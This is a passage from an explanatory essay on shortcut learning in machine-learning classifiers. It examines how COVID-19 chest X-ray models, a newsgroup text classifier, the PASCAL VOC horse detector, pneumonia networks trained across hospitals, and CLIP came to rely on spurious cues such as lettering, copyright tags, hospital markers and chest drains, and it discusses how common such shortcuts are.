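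Roberts and colleagues also read papers rather than testing networks, so their review doesn't count shortcuts. For 38 of the 61 papers, they wrote that they could not judge bias in the features at all because a neural network had selected those features. Many of the faults they list, such as small samples and missing confidence intervals, have little to do with shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which Roberts co-wrote, claims that shortcut learning is a major reason for the lack of usable models. That is a fair reading of the wider literature, but the numbers in the review don't establish it.

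Roberts and colleagues also misleadingly report that Maguolo and Nanni could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68 after excluding the lungs. That was the highest AUC in the tests that left out a collection, and the lowest was 0.36.

### Children, patients lying down, and hospital lettering

Most popular versions of the COVID story seem to come from three examples in the July 2021 MIT Technology Review article, which drew on interviews with Derek Driggs, a co-author of the Cambridge review, and Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University.

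The article's first example is that many teams made the mistake of using chest scans of children to represent patients without COVID, and so "the AIs learned to identify kids, not covid". The use of children's scans is well documented. Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 papers they reviewed used a pneumonia collection whose patients were all between one and five years old, usually without mentioning the patients' ages. But the claim about what the AIs learned is an inference. Roberts and colleagues wrote that such a model "is likely to overperform", since it would only be telling children from adults, but they didn't test one.

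A network trained with children's X-rays as negative examples could plausibly have learned to recognize children, because a small child's chest looks different from an adult's. But it could also have used any other mark of the collection the images came from. With the lungs blacked out, AlexNet separated the children's X-rays from the COVID images with an AUC of 0.993, and separated two large general collections, NIH and CheXpert, with an AUC of 0.999. Radiographers also use less radiation for children, which may change how an image looks. Removing the children doesn't solve the problem. COVIDxB8 took its negative images from a different collection, and the networks trained on it still failed on Spanish patients.

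The story about patients lying down concerns a single model, which MIT Technology Review reports Driggs's own group trained on a mixture of scans of patients lying down and standing up. Patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict serious illness from their position. It was therefore a research model for predicting severity, not a COVID detector, and the people who built it noticed the flaw. The article gives no figures and cites no experiment. The Cambridge review warns only in general terms that algorithms "might associate more severe disease" with the view of the X-ray instead of with its contents.

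Position is also less clearly a shortcut than lettering. Like a dermatologist's ruler, it reflects a professional's judgement of the patient, and a doctor needs to know the view to read the image. *Mask of Truth* reproduces a radiologist's comment on one X-ray that the diagnosis would depend heavily on whether the beam had come from the front or the back. Detecting the view may therefore be legitimate, as long as the network uses it to interpret the lungs and not as a substitute for them.

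MIT Technology Review reports that some models had learned to recognise the typeface that particular hospitals used to label their scans, so lettering from hospitals with sicker patients became a sign of COVID risk. It doesn't name the models or the people who found this. The closest published experiment is the Washington team's text swap from the same year, which supports the general point that networks can rely on writing in an X-ray. But it didn't isolate the font, and it concerned whether patients had COVID, not how seriously ill a hospital's patients were.

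*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a later paper from the Cambridge collaboration, provides some further support from a different task, recognising frontal X-rays. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images, while networks trained on images without text did well with or without text in the test images.

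The details that retellings omit are mostly about who did what. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The COVID testbed and AI* copies the sentence about patients lying down but omits the preceding sentence, which says Driggs's group had trained the model. In the blog's list, the flaw therefore seems to belong to the hundreds of tools in the headline. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* adds chest drains to the COVID shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) explains that chest drains are a well-known shortcut for a different condition, pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

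A 2025 thesis, *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, describes an experiment with 12 established networks and three public X-ray collections. The coloured maps for correctly classified images seldom centred on the lungs, and the thesis says this shows that networks are "cheating" by using text and the marks of medical devices. The maps are a reason to test that explanation, but they don't prove it. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, from August 2026, is more careful. It says that COVID models "could exploit confounding factors", and mentions an earlier study in which the accuracy of pneumonia detection varied between hospital systems.

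### Whether hospitals used these models

DeGrave thought it "safe to assume that clinical use of these models is rare or nonexistent". Doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals worried about liability would hesitate to rely on a barely tested system. But this was an informed judgement, since DeGrave said complete information was unavailable. The Allen School article also reports evidence that multiple hospitals had installed COVID-Net, though it isn't clear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

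Wynants and Driggs were more worried. They told MIT Technology Review that hospitals had already used a few of the algorithms they had reviewed, and Wynants feared that these "may have harmed patients", though neither described a patient who had been harmed. Their view conflicts less with DeGrave's than it seems to, because DeGrave was talking about X-ray detectors, while the review that Wynants led covered 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID or predicting its course, many of which did not use images.

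The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an outsider would have struggled to find out about a misdiagnosis, let alone trace it to a letter in the corner of an X-ray. According to Wynants, some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies that sold them AI systems, and doctors sometimes told her they weren't allowed to say which software they used. One company marketing such algorithms didn't answer her questions.

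### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since developed better ways to change one thing at a time in an X-ray. *Mask of Truth* continued the masking experiments, comparing AUCs with different parts of the image covered, and found strong evidence of shortcut learning in chest X-rays. *RoentMod*, from 2026, uses a generative model to produce modified X-rays that help find and correct shortcuts.

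*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this approach to the direction of the beam. The researchers selected X-rays from an NIH collection so that the view was associated with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), at ten strengths from 0.50 to 0.95. They trained a classifier on each selection, then generated versions of the test images as if taken from the other view and checked whether the answers changed. The classifiers' reliance on the view showed up in this test but not in ordinary accuracy figures. Adding such generated images to the training data reduced the reliance without worsening the detection of effusion. The researchers had planted this shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

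Newer research also supports Janizek's comment to Physics World that better data made far more difference than a new network design. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes a comparison across four large chest X-ray collections in which no design performed consistently well when the source changed, and attributes this more to the datasets than to the networks. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, gives a more encouraging example. One group trained a model on 341,355 examinations from 15 American hospitals and clinics and tested it on another 20,000, where it did about as well as expert readers. Those images are private, however, so outsiders can't easily check what the model relies on.

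Researchers still publish COVID classifiers without looking for shortcuts. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, from 2026, describes a network that distinguishes COVID-19 from viral pneumonia. The researchers trained it on public data and tested it on patients from a separate hospital, which is more than most teams did in 2020. But only 59 of those patients had viral pneumonia, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't cover markers, borders or the area outside the lungs to see whether the network's predictions changed.

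## Shortcuts that researchers found without planting them

Researchers assembled the COVID datasets hurriedly during an emergency, and nobody planted the shortcuts in them. Shortcuts have also turned up by accident in datasets that people had used for years. In these cases, a model trained in the ordinary way got a good score, and someone discovered only later that it relied on an irrelevant cue. People mistakenly say this happened with the huskies. In two of the best-documented cases, the model was not a neural network.

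### Newsgroup posts about religion

One of these accidental shortcuts was in the newsgroup classifier from the husky paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on a public collection called 20 Newsgroups to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was a support vector machine, not a neural network. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples. This one could draw curved boundaries, which made it hard to interpret.

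The classifier's accuracy fell from 94.0% on held-out posts to 57.3% on web pages about religion, and Ribeiro and colleagues found part of the reason by running LIME on a post. The most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. LIME works by deleting words, so a large weight for "Posting" is rough evidence that the classifier relied on that word in that post. Removing many such words before training raised accuracy on the web pages to 69.0%, but that doesn't show how much any one of them mattered.

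The classifier must have used cues other than "Posting" to reach 94.0% accuracy, probably including ordinary religious vocabulary and the names of frequent posters. "Posting" appeared in only 22% of the training messages, so if the two classes were the same size, a rule that labelled every message containing it as atheism and the rest as Christianity would be right about 72% of the time.

People with no training in machine learning could partly correct the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, showed them which words influenced the classifier's decisions on ten messages, and asked which words it should not use. Ten people each removed words from the original classifier, five new people did the same for each of the ten results, and a final round produced 250 classifiers. Each person spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round. With the better way of choosing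 messages, they removed about 200 words over the three rounds, and accuracy on the web pages improved even though the workers didn't know those pages existed.

They succeeded partly because this shortcut is easy to recognise. The researchers had asked them to look for bad words, and "Host" is plainly irrelevant to religion. The participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had a harder job because they had to notice unknown cues in pictures.

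### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

The horse photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images of 20 kinds of object, which researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), software gathered the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often had watermarks. The organisers and participants missed the tags for many years.

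Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found shortcuts they had not planted while comparing two image classifiers. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image as a long list of statistics and passes the list to a linear support vector machine. The second was a neural network trained on ImageNet and then adjusted to PASCAL VOC, a much smaller collection. Over all 20 classes, the network was clearly better, with an average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%. For horses the two were almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

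The team used layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method that divides a model's output score among the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse. The map for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where the researchers looked closely and saw the tag.

They then tested the suspicion by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. In a later paper, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the picture, but with the tag it did. (Lapuschkin is the Sebastian Bach of the first paper, under a new surname.)

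These edits changed only the tag, so they are direct evidence that the classifier relied on it, though the researchers describe only a few edited pictures. They also compared tagged and untagged horse photographs across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. If the tagged photographs had been easier to recognise, the network should have done better on them too.

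The Fisher vector classifier used the copyright tags, so accounts that attribute this to the neural network confuse the two models. But the comparison doesn't show that neural networks can't learn to rely on such tags. This one had already been trained on far more photographs. It also received smaller images, scaled to 256 pixels on the longest side, while the Fisher vector classifier received images of up to 480 pixels, so the tag may have been harder to detect.

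The 2019 paper showed that the network used more than the object to recognise aeroplanes, contrary to Bach and colleagues' earlier conclusion that neural networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its surroundings. The researchers had accidentally created this shortcut themselves. The network needed square inputs, so they had extended wide photographs by copying the pixels along their borders. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced smooth strips of blue sky at the top and bottom, which the network learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane.

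The researchers had already looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut. They found it with a program that groups similar maps, which put several aeroplane photographs together because their maps highlighted the edges of the pictures. To check whether the network was using the strips along those edges, the researchers filled them in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky-blue strips raised it for pictures of other things. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the strips were a partial shortcut.

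In the same paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues cite the husky classifier as another example of a model learning an artifact, but they don't mention that its makers had planted the snow.

### Pneumonia and the hospital the X-ray came from

Two years before the COVID audits, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a neural network trained at some hospitals would work at others. The network was a DenseNet-121 built for research, and the data were 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network at Indiana University.

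According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the hospital's pneumonia labels also included cases in which a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

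| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

People usually quote the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the last row, but the same network scored even lower within each of its home hospitals than in Indiana, with 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. The pooled score of 0.931 is so high because a network can also raise it by telling the two hospitals apart. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test, and 20% of the others, came from Mount Sinai. By the formula for a pure ruler detector, a program that only identified the hospital would have an AUC of ½ + (0.92 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

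The table also contains good evidence that the pooled network learned to use the hospital in its predictions. Adding the NIH images to the training data raised the score on the pooled test from 0.862 to 0.931, but the scores within each hospital barely improved, from 0.802 to 0.805 at one and from 0.717 to 0.733 at the other. Most of the gain must therefore have come from ranking patients at one hospital above patients at the other.

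The pooled network did better on the Indiana data than either network trained at one hospital. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so this could be chance, but it suggests that pooling mostly inflated the internal score and did little harm to the network's performance. Across the whole study, the networks performed significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons. The two comparisons that showed no clear drop both used the small Indiana dataset.

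Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the association between hospital and pneumonia. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
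| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored on the two hospitals it had trained on. When the disease was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. The Indiana scores are too uncertain to show how much the imbalance hurt the network elsewhere (the 95% confidence interval for the lowest one runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the rise in scores at the two training hospitals is clear. The researchers set the strength of the association between hospital and disease in this experiment, but the marks that identified each hospital were already in the images.

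To test how easily a network could recognise these marks, the team trained a separate one to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right were especially influential, because they often differed between hospitals. But covering the markers would not have hidden the source. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 73% of the regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

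The metal markers influenced the network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia network could use the markers indirectly, but they don't report removing them from an X-ray to see whether the pneumonia score changed, so the study doesn't show that a network diagnosed pneumonia from the markers.

The problem can also arise inside one hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned why this was so easy only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

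### Chest drains, logos and a change of software

Zech and colleagues also warned about chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A drain in an X-ray is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. A network that relied on drains could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who have just arrived at an emergency department.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026) cites earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The newer study examined MedCLIP, which learns from X-rays and medical text together. The researchers left MedCLIP unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap.

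Both results suggest a shortcut, but neither isolates the effect of the drain. Collapsed lungs might look different in patients with drains for reasons unrelated to the drain itself, and nobody in these comparisons removed a drain from an image and ran the model again. The drain labels are also poor. A neural network, not a person, decided which of the patients without pneumothorax had drains. When the 2026 team looked at five images themselves, they found drains in three that were labeled as having none. According to these labels, 63% of the test images with pneumothorax and 46% of the others contained a drain, so a model that detected only drains would score just 0.59 or so. The association between drains and pneumothorax might be stronger with better labels.

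Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, more directly tested CLIP, a widely used model that learns from images and their captions. Their explanation method showed that CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because both had a written logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the trucks. The researchers then used CLIP's output to sort photographs into eight kinds of truck, with 85.0% accuracy. When they added a logo to every photograph, accuracy fell to 80.5%. The trucks had not changed, so the classifier must have been reacting to the logos, but it mostly used other things, since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

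Kauffmann and colleagues found a stranger case in software that looks for manufacturing defects. It uses a simple distance calculation, with no neural network, to compare a photograph of a product with photographs of good ones, and raises an alarm if the pixels differ too much. The explanations showed that some alarms depended on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the software missed rose from 4% to 26%. A factory that made the same seemingly harmless change could start to ship faulty products without knowing why.

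### How common such shortcuts are

These cases show that unplanned shortcuts occur in text and images, in old and new kinds of model, and in datasets that many people have examined. But no one can infer from them whether 5% or 50% of trained models rely on a shortcut.

Kauffmann and colleagues write that such effects are "widespread" in the kind of learning they studied. They found them in several models, though they chose which models and tasks to examine, and two of the three models in the truck test didn't use the logo. A few examples can show that a problem isn't confined to one model, but estimating how common it is also requires counting the models that don't have it.

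Journals rarely publish checks that find no shortcut. Suppose 1,000 teams each check one model, and journals publish 20 of the shortcuts they find. Readers would see 20 articles whether 50 of the models relied on shortcuts or 500 did. Researchers also tend to look for shortcuts where they expect to find them, as Zech and colleagues did when they compared hospitals.

The published cases are less independent than they look. NIH chest X-rays appear in the pneumonia study, both of the drain results and several of the COVID experiments. Researchers find shortcuts in this collection partly because it is public and so can be inspected. Private collections, including those behind many commercial products, may contain more or fewer shortcuts.

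Other shortcuts probably go unnoticed. Researchers who were checking explanation maps for shortcuts missed the padding around the aeroplanes. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes research in which networks used cues in medical images that people can't easily see. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for a study of prostate biopsies, warns that tests on new patients can also miss a shortcut when the same scanner is associated with more severe cancer in both the training and the validation data. Using a single machine doesn't fully solve the problem. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* points out that sensors wear out and software changes, so the scan date can become a shortcut if a clinic scans its healthy volunteers before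 its patients.

It is easier to show that features a model could use as shortcuts are common. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* trained three types of network to tell two lung cancers apart on microscope slides from several medical centres. When a centre supplied slides of only one cancer for training, all three got better at recognising that cancer in the centre's other slides and worse at recognising the one it hadn't supplied. The differences between centres were already in the slides, but the researchers arranged which cancer each centre contributed, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary datasets are that unbalanced.

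Even if people could inspect every model, they would have to agree on what to count. The Fisher vector system had a separate detector for each of the 20 classes. Its reliance on the tag in horse photographs could count as one faulty system out of one, one faulty detector out of 20, or a problem in a fifth of the horse photographs. The same system also recognised boats mainly by the water under them, and people may disagree about whether that is a shortcut or a sensible use of context. *RoentMod* raises a similar difficulty with models that look for several diseases at once, which may treat signs of one disease as evidence of another that often accompanies it.

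A useful estimate of how common shortcuts are would need a defined group of models, such as all the chest X-ray classifiers that hospitals in one country bought in a given year. Researchers would pick models at random from that group, test each one with the same edits to the same images, set in advance how large a change in the output counts as reliance, and publish the results for every model, including those that passed. This would show what share of models rely on the tested cues, and the share that rely on any shortcut would be at least as high.
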